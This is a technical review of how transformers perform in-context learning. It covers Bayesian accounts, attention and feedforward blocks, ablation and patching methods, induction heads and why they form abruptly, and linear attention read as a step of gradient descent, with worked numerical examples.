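# Mechanisms of in-context learning in deep transformers

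## In-context learning and the parts of a transformer

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to adapt to a task from examples in its input, with all of its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) fixed. Most research on it concerns transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current large language models. A language model takes a text, cut into short units called tokens, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Suppose the text is:

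> hot: cold, tall: short, early: late, big:

A capable model puts most of the probability on "small", although nothing in the text names the task. If the examples before "big:" are instead English words with their French translations, the same model with the same weights will favour "grand".

The term comes from the work on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) described two nested loops. In the outer loop, training adjusts the weights over a very large body of text. The inner loop, which they called in-context learning, takes place within a single forward pass, one run of the network from input to output. They contrasted this with fine-tuning, which changes the weights using thousands of labelled examples of one task. Their "few-shot" prompts typically held 10 to 100 examples, as many as would fit into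 the model's window of 2,048 tokens. They deliberately left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one it met in training. Recognition seems more likely for opposites, since English text is full of them, but this is less obvious for a prompt that pairs words with made-up codes.

### Examples that share a hidden variable

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write a prompt of this kind as $[(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_N,y_N),x_q]$. In the prompt above, $x_1$ is "hot", $y_1$ is "cold", and the query $x_q$ is "big". Theoretical work adds an assumption about where the examples come from. Every prompt has a context variable $\theta$, a hidden quantity that all its examples share, such as the rule "give the opposite" or the coefficients of a regression. The prior $\rho_0(\theta)$ is the distribution from which context variables come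 during training. Given $\theta$, the examples are independent of one another. With $z_i=(x_i,y_i)$ for the $i$-th example, the joint distribution in the notation of Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, is

$$P(z_1,\dots,z_N)=\int d\theta\,\rho_0(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{N}p(z_i\mid\theta).$$

The product gives the probability of the examples under one value of $\theta$, and the integral averages over all possible values of $\theta$. The examples are independent only if $\theta$ is known. Otherwise, seeing "hot: cold" makes "tall: short" more likely, because both pairs suggest the same rule. The order of the examples doesn't affect the product. This is an idealisation, since reordering the examples can change a real language model's output.

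For each training prompt, the experimenter draws a new $\theta$ from the prior, generates $N$ examples and a query from it, and masks the query's $y$. The network predicts the masked $y$, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to lower the prediction error. Because $\theta$ changes between prompts, the network cannot do well by storing one answer and has to extract what it needs from the examples.

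Probability theory fixes the best possible prediction for this setting. Writing $Z$ for the $N$ examples, it is

$$p(y\mid x_q,Z)=\int p(y\mid x_q,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid x_q,Z)\,d\theta .$$

Statisticians call this the posterior predictive distribution. It averages the predictions under every possible $\theta$, weighting each by the probability of $\theta$ given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, that probability is the prior probability of $\theta$ times the probability of the prompt under $\theta$, rescaled so that the total over all $\theta$ is one.

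A small calculation shows how examples change the probability of each rule. Suppose only two rules are possible, "give the opposite" with prior probability 0.1 and "give some related word" with prior probability 0.9, and each pair in the prompt has probability 0.8 under the first rule and 0.2 under the second. Each example then multiplies the odds in favour of the first rule by four, so its probability rises from 10% to 31% after one example, 64% after two and 88% after three. With enough examples, the average over rules approaches the prediction of a single rule, although no step in the calculation selects that rule.

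Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed this as an account of language models. One of their prompts states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". In their account, $\theta$ is a concept that runs through a whole document, such as the pattern of short biographies, where a nationality tends to follow a name. A model that predicts long documents well must infer such concepts, and it can use the same ability on a prompt. Prompts differ from ordinary documents, however, because a biography usually goes on from nationality to occupation, while the prompt jumps from "German" to another person's name. Xie and colleagues therefore assume that what each example reveals about $\theta$ outweighs the error that these unnatural jumps introduce.

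The Bayesian formula specifies the best output but not how a network computes it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes the network's inference as "amortized" because training does the work of inference once, and the forward pass then approximates the result without an explicit list of rules or a written-down prior. Quite different internal computations could give nearly the same predictions, so explaining the mechanism requires examining the components.

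### The residual stream

A transformer holds one vector for each token position and updates it layer by layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. It starts out as the token's embedding, a learned vector that stands for that token. Each layer has an attention block, made up of several attention heads, and a feedforward block, and all of them add their outputs to the stream:

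$$h_\ell=h_{\ell-1}+\sum_j a_{\ell j}+m_\ell .$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of the $j$-th attention head in that layer, and $m_\ell$ is the output of the feedforward block. After the last layer, a linear map and a normalisation turn the vector into probabilities for the next token. The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling of the vector that most models apply before each block.

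Each block only adds to the residual stream, so the final vector is the sum of the embedding and all the block outputs, and researchers can study each term separately. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, whereas a single head often works with 64 or 128, so different heads can write to separate directions without interfering. A head's output remains available to all the layers that follow unless a later block cancels it.

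### Softmax attention and linear attention

Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions. In each head, learned matrices turn the vector $h_i$ at position $i$ into a query $q_i=W_Qh_i$, a key $k_i=W_Kh_i$ and a value $v_i=W_Vh_i$. (Every position has a query vector in this sense, including the position of the query that ends the prompt.) In standard softmax attention, the head at position $i$ gives every position $j$ a weight $w_{ij}$ and produces the output $a_i$:

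$$w_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{r=1}^{i}e^{s_{ir}}}\quad\text{with}\quad s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}},\qquad a_i=W_O\,(w_{i1}v_1+\dots+w_{ii}v_i) .$$

The dot product $q_i\cdot k_j$ scores how well the key at position $j$ matches the query at position $i$. The softmax, the first fraction, turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then averages the values with these weights. In a language model, $j$ runs only up to $i$, so no position has access to later text. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of dimensions of a key, keeps the scores similar in size across heads of different widths.

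Elhage and colleagues point out that, in this formula, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine which positions information comes from, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what information moves. At the last colon of the word-pair prompt, one head could average information from "cold", "short" and "late" while another copies the identity of "big".

Softmax attention is expensive for long texts, because $N$ tokens require about $N^2$ scores. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, reduced the cost by replacing the exponential with a product $\phi(q_i)\cdot\phi(k_j)$, where $\phi$ is a fixed function applied to each vector separately. They kept the denominator and chose $\phi$ so that all weights stay positive. Theoretical studies of in-context learning usually go further and use the raw products $q_i\cdot k_j$ with no softmax and no denominator. Linear attention in this plain form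 is

$$a_i=W_O\,\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}v_j\,(k_j\cdot q_i)=W_O\left(\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}v_jk_j^{\top}\right)q_i .$$

The second expression is the first with the brackets moved. The query $q_i$ is the same in every term of the sum, so it can be factored out, leaving a matrix that does not depend on the query. The network can compute this matrix once from the context and multiply it by every query. If keys and values have 64 dimensions each, the matrix has 4,096 entries, however long the context is. This matrix is a pooled statistic, meaning an average over the context tokens of some function of each token, available to every position. In a model that processes text from left to right, the matrix becomes a running sum to which each new token adds the product of its value and key.

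Softmax attention has no exact shortcut of this kind. Katharopoulos and colleagues note that the function $\phi$ that would reproduce the exponential has infinitely many dimensions, so no finite matrix can replace the context, and each query must be compared with the individual tokens. However, softmax attention can concentrate its weight sharply on a few of those tokens. If one token in a context has a score of 5 and fifty others each have a score of 1, the first token receives 5/55 of the total weight, or 9%, under linear attention and 52% under softmax attention. Doubling all the scores, which a head can do by enlarging its query vectors, leaves the linear share at 9% and raises the softmax share to 98%.

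The two forms therefore suit different accounts of in-context learning. Copying from one place in the prompt requires sharp selection. The standard example is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. But if the examples are independent given $\theta$, no single example has a special role and their order carries no information. Raj and Reddy argue that pooling may be enough for such tasks, and that it ignores order by construction.

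### The feedforward block

The feedforward block, also called a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, acts on each position separately and identically. Its original form, from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, is

$$\mathrm{FFN}(h)=\max(0,\,hW_1+b_1)\,W_2+b_2 .$$

The first matrix expands the vector, from 512 to 2,048 dimensions in the original model. The maximum sets all negative entries to zero, and the second matrix brings the result back to the original size. Many later models use a smoother function in place of the maximum. The block at the position of "big" gets information about "cold" or "short" only through what attention has already added to the stream there. Because the block is nonlinear, it can respond to combinations of features in a way that no weighted average of values can.

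Much of the theory leaves out the MLP block because it is hard to analyse. Elhage and colleagues studied attention-only models with at most two layers, and called the omission of MLP blocks "a major weakness" of their work.

### Two test tasks

Nobody knows the prior over context variables in internet text, so nobody can calculate the ideal prediction for a real language model. To run exact tests, researchers train small transformers on artificial tasks whose prior they choose.

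In the linear regression task, each example is a pair of a vector $x$ and a number

$$y=\theta\cdot x+\eta ,$$

where $\eta$ is random noise. The vector of regression weights $\theta$ is the context variable. It stays the same within a prompt and changes from one prompt to the next. The query is a new $x$ with its $y$ masked, and the usual measure of error is the squared difference between the prediction and $\theta\cdot x$.

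What makes the task useful is that for some priors the ideal answer has a simple form. As Zhao sets out, if the entries of $\theta$ are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and variance $s^2$, and the noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, the best prediction is that of ridge regression,

$$\hat y=x_q^{\top}(X^{\top}X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}y,\qquad \lambda=\sigma^2/s^2 ,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the example inputs, $y$ on the right-hand side is the list of their outputs and $I$ is the identity matrix. In one dimension, take the examples $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$ and the query 3. Ordinary least squares finds a slope of 2 and predicts 6. Ridge regression with $\lambda=1$ finds a slope of $10/6$ and predicts 5, because the prior makes slopes near zero more probable and two noisy examples are thin evidence against it. The prediction is linear in the query, but it depends on the examples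 in a nonlinear way through the matrix inverse, so even this modest task demands a real computation from the network. Other priors have other ideal answers, and an experimenter can change the prior to see whether the network's behaviour changes with it.

The second task uses sequences from Markov chains. A Markov chain moves between a few states, and the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. The context variable is the table of these transition probabilities. Suppose one chain with states A and B moves to A 90% of the time after an A and 50% of the time after a B. In the long run, it spends five sixths of its time in A. A second chain moves to A with probability 5/6 whatever the current state is, so its long-run share of A is the same. The two chains can therefore be distinguished by counting neighbouring pairs (2-point statistics) but not by counting single states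 (1-point statistics). The difference matters for prediction because, after a B, the probability of A is 50% in the first chain and 83% in the second.

The states of such a sequence are not independent given $\theta$, unlike the examples in the regression task, so a product of transition probabilities replaces $\prod_i p(z_i\mid\theta)$ in the formulas above. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, use chains with ten states. They draw $K$ transition tables at random before training and generate every training sequence from one of these $K$ fixed chains. A larger $K$ makes the training data more varied. A network could in principle store all the tables in its weights and use the context only to identify which one applies, or it could estimate the transition probabilities from the sequence itself. Testing the network on chains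 outside the training set distinguishes these two strategies, because stored tables are of little use there.

### Ablation, patching and reduced models

Researchers rely on interventions to study the mechanism behind a prediction, because good predictions alone do not reveal it. In an ablation, they remove a component's output or replace it with an average, then measure how the prediction changes. Gibson and colleagues ablate single connections. They treat the network as a graph in which each block receives input from earlier ones, replace the vector that passes along one connection with its average over a batch of sequences, and measure how far the predicted distribution moves. The average is usually a better replacement than zero because it removes whatever is specific to the current sequence while keeping the vector close to its normal range. A zero vector may put later layers into a state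 that never occurs in ordinary use. If the prediction gets worse, the network needed the component for that input. The component may still matter even if the prediction stays the same, since another part of the network may do the same job.

Patching copies an internal activation from one run of the model into another. Todd and colleagues start with a prompt whose outputs they have shuffled, for example "hot: late, tall: cold, early: short, big:". The format and the vocabulary stay the same, but the pairs no longer follow a rule. While the model processes this prompt, they replace the output of one attention head by the average output of that head over many intact prompts for the task. The effect of the head is the resulting change in the probability of the correct answer,

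$$f(\tilde p\mid a:=\bar a)[y]-f(\tilde p)[y],$$

where $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt, $\bar a$ the average output and $y$ the correct answer. The same logic applies to function vectors, internal vectors that carry the task from one prompt to another. Shuffling is not a perfect control, as Todd and colleagues acknowledge, because a model can guess some tasks even from wrong labels.

Zhao recommends dividing a patch's effect by the difference between the intact and corrupted runs. If the probability of "small" is 0.9 with the intact prompt, 0.1 with the shuffled one and 0.5 after the patch, the patch has recovered half of the behaviour. A large recovery is evidence that the activation carries relevant information, though other activations may carry it too. A failed patch is harder to interpret, since the copied activation may be incompatible with the run it was inserted into. Raj and Reddy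 use patching to look for damage rather than recovery. They take the keys a model computes for one context and insert them while it processes a context with a different $\theta$. If the model adapts its keys to what it has already inferred about $\theta$, the inserted keys should make its predictions worse.

A third approach is to train a reduced model that can do only what a theory allows. In the main model of Raj and Reddy, each attention head passes on a single number, the stored representation of each example never changes, and the feedforward blocks between the attention steps affect the computation only by setting the keys. They compare three versions of this model: one with many layers, one with a single layer that passes on the same total number of values, and one with a single layer and no feedforward blocks. The theory gives an expected error for each, which can be checked by training.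 Designs like this leave little room for an unexpected mechanism. But a reduced model that succeeds shows only that its components are sufficient for the task. A language model with billions of weights may solve the same task in another way, and finding out requires ablation or patching in that model.

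## Induction heads: finding a match in the context and copying what followed

Researchers understand the induction head better than any other mechanism of in-context learning, having studied it with ablations, replacement experiments and reduced models. It completes patterns that have already occurred in the context. If a story mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches another "Mrs", an induction head raises the probability of "Dursley". Elhage and colleagues first described induction heads in two-layer attention-only models. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, then argued that these heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size.

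### The circuit in two layers

An induction head continues the sequence A B C A with B. A single attention layer can't do this. The weight that a head at position 4 gives to position 2 depends only on the vectors at those two positions. Before any attention has taken place, these vectors represent A and B, and neither contains the information that B came right after an A.

A head in the first layer supplies this fact. It gives nearly all of its weight to the position just before, and so adds a copy of the preceding token to each position. The copy goes into directions of the residual stream that the token's own embedding does not use:

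| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A |
| Copy of the preceding token | none | A | B | C |

In the second layer, the induction head forms its query from the token at position 4, which is A, and its keys from the copies. Only position 2 holds a copy of A, so the softmax gives it almost all the weight. The values come from the tokens themselves, so the head adds a representation of B to the stream at position 4, and the output layer turns this into a higher probability for B. The same weights would continue X Y Z X with Y, because the head compares the current token with the copies, whatever that token is.

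This structure can be visible in the weights. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a model with two single-head attention layers on lists of items and labels. In the first layer, the largest entries of the combined query and key matrices linked each position to the one before it. In the second layer, the largest entries linked each token to the copy of the same token.

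In two-layer models trained on ordinary text, the simple circuit accounts for most, but not all, of what the induction head does. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described a test in which researchers replaced the attention of single heads in such models with an idealised pattern. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss that ablating the head would have caused. For the induction head, a simple rule based on exact matches recovered about 65%, and matching on the last two tokens added another 10%.

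Olsson and colleagues also saw signs of another route to the same behaviour in GPT-2, in which the earlier head copies the position of the previous match and the later head shifts that position forward by one. Because the weights of large models with feedforward blocks are much harder to analyse, they define an induction head by its behaviour on a random token sequence that occurs twice. The head must attend to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token, and its output must raise the score of the token it attends to. The sequence is random so that the model can't rely on having memorised which words tend to go together.

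### Averaging over several matches

If the current token has occurred several times, the second head divides its weight among all the matches, so its output averages what followed them. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) showed in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* that this average solves the Markov chain task. They trained two-layer attention-only transformers on chains with two or three states, with a new transition table for every sequence, and the models' predictions came close to the Bayesian optimum.

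In the sequence A B A C A B B A, the current state is the final A. The first layer has copied A into positions 2, 4 and 6, where the states are B, C and B. The second head puts a third of its weight on each of these positions, so it outputs two thirds B and one third C, which are the frequencies of the states that followed A in the sequence.

The best prediction is slightly different. If every set of transition probabilities out of A is equally likely in advance, it is

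$$\hat P(b\mid a)=\frac{m_{ab}+1}{n_a+C},$$

where $m_{ab}$ counts how often $b$ followed $a$, $n_a$ counts all the transitions out of $a$, and $C$ is the number of states.

| Possible next state | Occurrences in the sequence | Occurrences after A | Induction head | Best prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

A predictor that counted single states would favour A, the most common state, although A never followed A. The induction head avoids this mistake but gives A a probability of zero, which is too confident after three observations. Correcting for this matters less in longer contexts. If B had followed A 200 times out of 300, the raw frequency would be 66.7% and the corrected estimate 66.3%. Gibson and colleagues point out that a feedforward block after the second head can make the correction and also convert the frequencies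 into the logarithms that the output layer needs.

*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) extends the task to chains whose next state depends on the last $k$ states. Counting exact matches, with suitable smoothing, remains optimal as long as the transition probabilities for different contexts are independent. If contexts with the same ending have similar probabilities, a count for one is also evidence about the others. A head that averages only over exact matches doesn't use this evidence.

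### The evidence from language models

Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion weights, at successive points in training. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss, the negative log-probability of the correct token, is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. This is a broader measure than the few-shot tasks Brown and colleagues used. In models with more than one layer, the difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats in a narrow window, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed almost constant. (A gain of 0.4 nats multiplies the probability of the correct token by about 1.5.) Induction heads appeared in the same window. One-layer models cannot form induction heads, and they developed little in-context learning.

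On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. But they became worse at completing the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs".

Since other abilities might have arisen at the same time, Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. They let each head mix the key of a token with the key of the token before it,

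$$k_j\;\to\;s\,k_j+(1-s)\,k_{j-1},$$

with a trainable $s$ between 0 and 1. This gives a single layer the information that normally requires a previous-token head. One-layer models with the change did develop in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. The ablations gave stronger evidence. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning disappeared with the induction heads.

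The evidence was weaker for large models. The computation needed to ablate every head grows faster than the size of the model, and Olsson and colleagues had no full set of ablations for their large models. They also had only about 15 snapshots of each, so a coincidence in timing was weaker evidence. Feedforward blocks also make ablations harder to interpret. In an attention-only model, the output scores are approximately a sum of the heads' contributions, and removing a head measures its share. A feedforward block can combine the outputs of two heads and may still work reasonably well when one is missing, so each head looks unimportant when removed alone. Removing a head that plays no real part can also do damage by pushing a feedforward block's inputs out of their normal range. Finally, the window might be when models first learn to combine heads across layers in general, in which case other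 circuits could have formed alongside induction heads and produced much of the in-context learning.

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) tracked three language models of about a billion weights each during training. Induction appeared early, after about 6 billion tokens in one model and 10 billion in another, but the heads responsible for it kept changing. In the third model, the two most selective induction heads at the first published snapshot had scores of 165 and 156, which fell to 3 and 1 by the end of training, so an ablation study of the finished model would miss both. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that ablating a head in a finished model shows that the model needs the head, not that the head's formation caused the ability to develop. The experiment with altered keys comes closer to testing whether it did, because altering the keys changes when the circuit can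 form.

### Why the circuit forms abruptly

Small models trained on Markov chains show the same kind of jump. Edelman and colleagues found that their models first predicted all states with equal probability, then used the frequencies of single states, and after a plateau switched rapidly to the frequencies of pairs. Gibson and colleagues explain the switch with a reduced model, the symmetry-constrained attention-only transformer.

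Every training sequence for this model comes from a new chain with ten states. All states are statistically alike, so the large query and key matrices reduce to a few numbers. Most of these stay at zero during training, and two parameters dominate the behaviour of the attention heads. The first, $\delta$, sets how strongly the first head prefers the previous position. The second, $\beta$, sets how strongly the second head prefers positions whose stored copy matches the current state. The attention weights are

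$$A^{(1)}_{ij}\propto e^{\delta\,[j=i-1]},\qquad A^{(2)}_{Nj}\propto e^{\beta\,r_j}.$$

Here $[j=i-1]$ is 1 for the previous position and 0 elsewhere. The number $r_j$ is the share of the first head's attention at position $j$ that falls on states equal to the current one, and $N$ is the length of the sequence. The model's prediction is a weighted mixture of four terms: the current state, the average from the first head, the average from the second head, and the average from both heads in succession. When all the weight is on the second head's average and $\beta$ and $\delta$ are both very large, the model is exactly a statistical induction head.

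At the start of training, $\beta$ and $\delta$ are zero and both heads average evenly over the sequence. The term that predicts a repeat of the current state is usually wrong, so its weight quickly falls to zero. The other three terms all give the frequencies of single states, so the model predicts from those frequencies during the plateau.

Neither parameter helps much without the other. If only $\delta$ is large, every position holds a clean copy of the previous state, but the second head does not use these copies. With only $\beta$ large, the second head compares the current state with averages over the whole sequence so far, which differ little between positions. In a rough calculation, the loss therefore depends only on the product $\beta\delta$, so its slope is zero where both are zero. This calculation does not explain why training moves towards positive values, since the product of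 two negative numbers is also positive.

Gibson and colleagues found the explanation in two small effects that the rough calculation averages away. Near the plateau, the loss is

$$\mathcal L\approx\mathcal L_{\text{plateau}}-c_\beta\,\beta-c_\delta\,\delta,\qquad c_\beta\approx\frac{I\,H_N}{3N},\qquad c_\delta\approx\frac{F_1}{3N}.$$

The effect on $\delta$ arises because, averaged over chains, the next state is slightly more likely than chance to equal the state before the current one. For example, a state that tends to repeat itself can fill three positions in a row. Attention to the previous position therefore helps a little even without an induction head. With ten states, this effect is $F_1=9/110$, or about 0.08.

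The effect on $\beta$ is subtler. Before the first head has learned anything, it stores at each position $i$ an average of all the states up to that point. Suppose that B often follows A. At positions that hold B, an A has often just occurred, so the average contains slightly more A than elsewhere. When the current state is A, a second head with a small positive $\beta$ therefore leans towards positions that hold B, which is the right prediction. One extra A changes an average over $i$ states by only about $1/i$, but the effects add up over the sequence to the harmonic number $H_N=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1N$, which grows like $\log N$. The factor $I$ measures how much the next state depends on the current one,

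$$I=\Big\langle\sum_a p_a^2\Big(\sum_b\frac{P(b\mid a)^2}{p_b}-1\Big)\Big\rangle ,$$

where $p_a$ is the long-run frequency of state $a$ and the angle brackets average over chains. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the inner bracket is never negative, and it is zero only if knowing the current state doesn't help.

Gradient descent therefore increases both parameters slowly, $\beta$ faster than $\delta$. When they reach about one, the loss begins to drop sharply, partly because of the exponential in the softmax. At position 1,000, the previous state receives 0.3% of the first head's attention if $\delta=1$, 13% if $\delta=5$ and 96% if $\delta=10$. Better copying by the first head also makes matching by the second more useful, and vice versa. Edelman and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a simplified linear model, in which the learning signal for the first layer grows as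 the second layer approaches its correct weights. They also found evidence that the simpler solution slows learning. Models trained on chains for which single-state frequencies were useless learned faster, even when tested on the original chains.

Because $\beta$ grows at a constant rate up to the cliff, the waiting time is inversely proportional to that rate:

$$\tau\sim\frac{N}{H_N}\sim\frac{N}{\log N}.$$

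Increasing the sequence length from 256 to 1,024 states should lengthen the wait by a factor of about 3.2, not 4. Gibson and colleagues confirmed the scaling in the reduced model and in a two-layer transformer without the first feedforward block. They tested the two small effects separately by redrawing the second-to-last state of each sequence after generating it, which removes the tendency to return but leaves the longer-range statistics intact. As the theory predicts, $\beta$ still grew in proportion to training time $t$, while $\delta$, which should now grow only through its link with $\beta$, grew as $t^2$.

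The formula applies only to plain stochastic gradient descent, to positional preferences that enter as a separate term in the attention score, and to training on a single prediction at the end of each sequence. Training on a prediction at every position, as language models do, changes the result to $N/(\log N)^2$, and experiments with plain gradient descent agree. With AdamW, a standard optimiser that rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients, the waiting time in such training hardly depends on $N$. With rotary position encoding, which builds position into the queries and keys by rotating them, the predicted scaling fails. The main two-layer transformer of Gibson and colleagues uses both AdamW and rotary encoding but still jumps abruptly to the induction solution, so the plateau and abrupt jump may be more general than the formula.

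Formation time also depends on the task. Muşat and colleagues studied lists of items and labels and derived a formation time that grows with the square of the context length. They proved that training in their simplified model involves only 19 effective parameters, and found that three are enough to form the induction head. Each of their lists contains one match for the query, and the items are independent random vectors. In a ten-state Markov chain, about a tenth of the positions match, and neighbouring states are correlated. Because the two laws describe different problems, they don't contradict each other.

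In real language models, the jump also seems to occur without a sudden cause. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which training samples contributed most to induction heads and found them spread evenly over training. Influential samples from earlier or later stages also worked in the critical window, and the heads kept developing even after the researchers masked 95% of the samples in that window. This fits a slow build-up towards a threshold, although the study did not measure anything like $\beta$ or $\delta$. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) found that batch size and context size together predict when the heads form, regardless of model size. Whether they form depends strongly on how often token pairs recur in the data and how reliably the second token follows the first.

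### Answers that are not in the context

An induction head can only promote tokens that the context already contains. In the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, early: late, big:", the last colon matches the three earlier colons, which are followed by "cold", "short" and "late". Exact copying would divide the probability among these three wrong answers. Matching on more of the preceding text doesn't help, since "big:" has not occurred before. Copying also fails in regression with the examples $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$ and the query 3, where the ridge prediction was 5, because an average of the labels 2 and 4 cannot exceed 4.

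Olsson and colleagues suggested that heads in larger models follow a looser version of the rule, matching tokens with similar meanings instead of identical tokens. In their model with 13 billion weights, one induction head handled lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2", where the number depends on the categories of the two words. At the final colon of a line, the head gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines with the right combination, though the prompt still contained the answers in this task. Another induction head took part in translation, attending to the word in the other language that corresponded to the next word of the translation. Its matching score was 0.85, but its copying score was only 0.20, compared with 0.89 for a head that copied literally. Olsson and colleagues guessed that later layers had to process its output further.

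Looser matching can find a relevant place in the context, but it does not turn "big" into "small". To do that, the model has to extract the relation between the words in each pair and apply it to a new word. Researchers have linked this ability to heads that carry function vectors. To study such abilities separately from copying, *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) masks part of the training loss so that models gain little from repeating earlier sequences, which suppresses induction throughout training.

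## Linear attention as a step of gradient descent

Unlike a head that copies or averages labels, linear attention can predict numbers beyond the range of the labels in the prompt, because its weights need not sum to one. Its output can also equal the prediction of a linear model after one step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. This equality can be proved in a few lines of algebra, but it is harder to establish whether trained transformers work this way, and researchers still disagree about whether large language models do.

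### One step from zero weights

Suppose that a linear model predicts $w\cdot x$ for an input $x$. Its squared loss on the $N$ examples, and the gradient of that loss, are

$$L(w)=\frac1{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w\cdot x_i-y_i)^2,\qquad \nabla L(w)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w\cdot x_i-y_i)\,x_i .$$

Gradient descent subtracts $\eta\nabla L(w)$ from $w$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If $w$ starts at zero, the model at first predicts zero for every example, and one step gives

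$$w=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i\,x_i,\qquad \hat y=w\cdot x_q=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_q).$$

A linear attention layer computes the same $\hat y$ if the key of each example is $x_i$, its value is $y_i$, the query vector is $x_q$ and the output matrix multiplies by $\eta$. The pooled statistic in both cases is $\beta=\frac1N\sum_i y_ix_i$.

The examples $x=(1,0)$ with $y=2$ and $x=(0,1)$ with $y=-1$ fit the rule $\theta=(2,-1)$. For these examples, $\beta=(1,-0.5)$, and its dot product with the query $(1,1)$ is 0.5. The layer therefore predicts 0.5 with $\eta=1$ and the correct answer, 1, with $\eta=2$.

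For the one-dimensional examples $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$, $\beta=(1\cdot2+2\cdot4)/2=5$, so the prediction for the query 3 is $15\eta$. A learning rate of $\eta=0.4$ gives the least-squares prediction, 6, and $\eta=1/3$ gives the ridge prediction, 5. But $\eta=2$, which was right for the first prompt, gives 30. The right rate depends on how spread out the inputs are, but a layer's weights fix one rate for all prompts.

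### The construction and the first experiments

The explicit construction comes from von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. Each token holds an input together with its label, $(x_i,y_i)$, and the query token is $(x_q,0)$. With zero starting weights and one-dimensional labels, the matrices are

$$W_K=W_Q=\begin{pmatrix}I&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_V=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_O=\eta I .$$

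The keys and queries contain only inputs, and the values contain only labels with their sign reversed. The layer acts on all tokens at once, so it also changes each example's label from $y_i$ to $y_i-w\cdot x_i$, which is the error that the linear model still makes on that example. The vector $w$ need not appear at any position, because the network updates the data instead of the weights.

The layers can therefore be stacked. In the two-dimensional example with $\eta=1$, the first layer changes the labels from 2 and −1 to 1 and −0.5, and the label slot of the query from 0 to −0.5. A second identical layer, applied to the remaining errors, moves the query's slot to −0.75, and a third moves it to −0.875. Reversing the sign at the end gives predictions of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, which approach 1 as three steps of gradient descent would.

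To test whether training produces these weights, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on noiseless regression prompts with ten examples in ten dimensions. They compared it with one gradient step whose learning rate they had tuned on 10,000 tasks. The predictions agreed almost perfectly, and so did their sensitivity to changes in the query. Both also got worse in the same way on inputs larger than those in training. The most direct evidence was that, after a simple correction of scale, the average of the trained and constructed weights had the same loss as either set alone.

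Networks with two and five layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. A variant called GD++ described them well. In this variant, each layer also transforms the inputs by

$$x_j\leftarrow(I-\gamma X^{\top}X)\,x_j ,$$

which shrinks them most in the directions where the prompt's inputs vary most, so that one learning rate suits all directions better. For five layers, a separate $\eta$ and $\gamma$ in each layer gave almost perfect agreement. However, averaging the trained and constructed weights now raised the loss, so the evidence for the deeper networks concerns their predictions more than their weights.

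### Why one layer takes one step

*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) studies a single layer of linear attention and proves that, for standard Gaussian inputs and regression weights, every layer with the lowest possible training loss implements one gradient step. The proof rewrites the loss as a constant plus the average squared distance between the layer's effective weight vector and the ridge regression solution. Linear attention can only multiply and add, so it cannot compute the inverse of $X^{\top}X+\lambda I$ that this solution requires, and the closest it can get is one gradient step.

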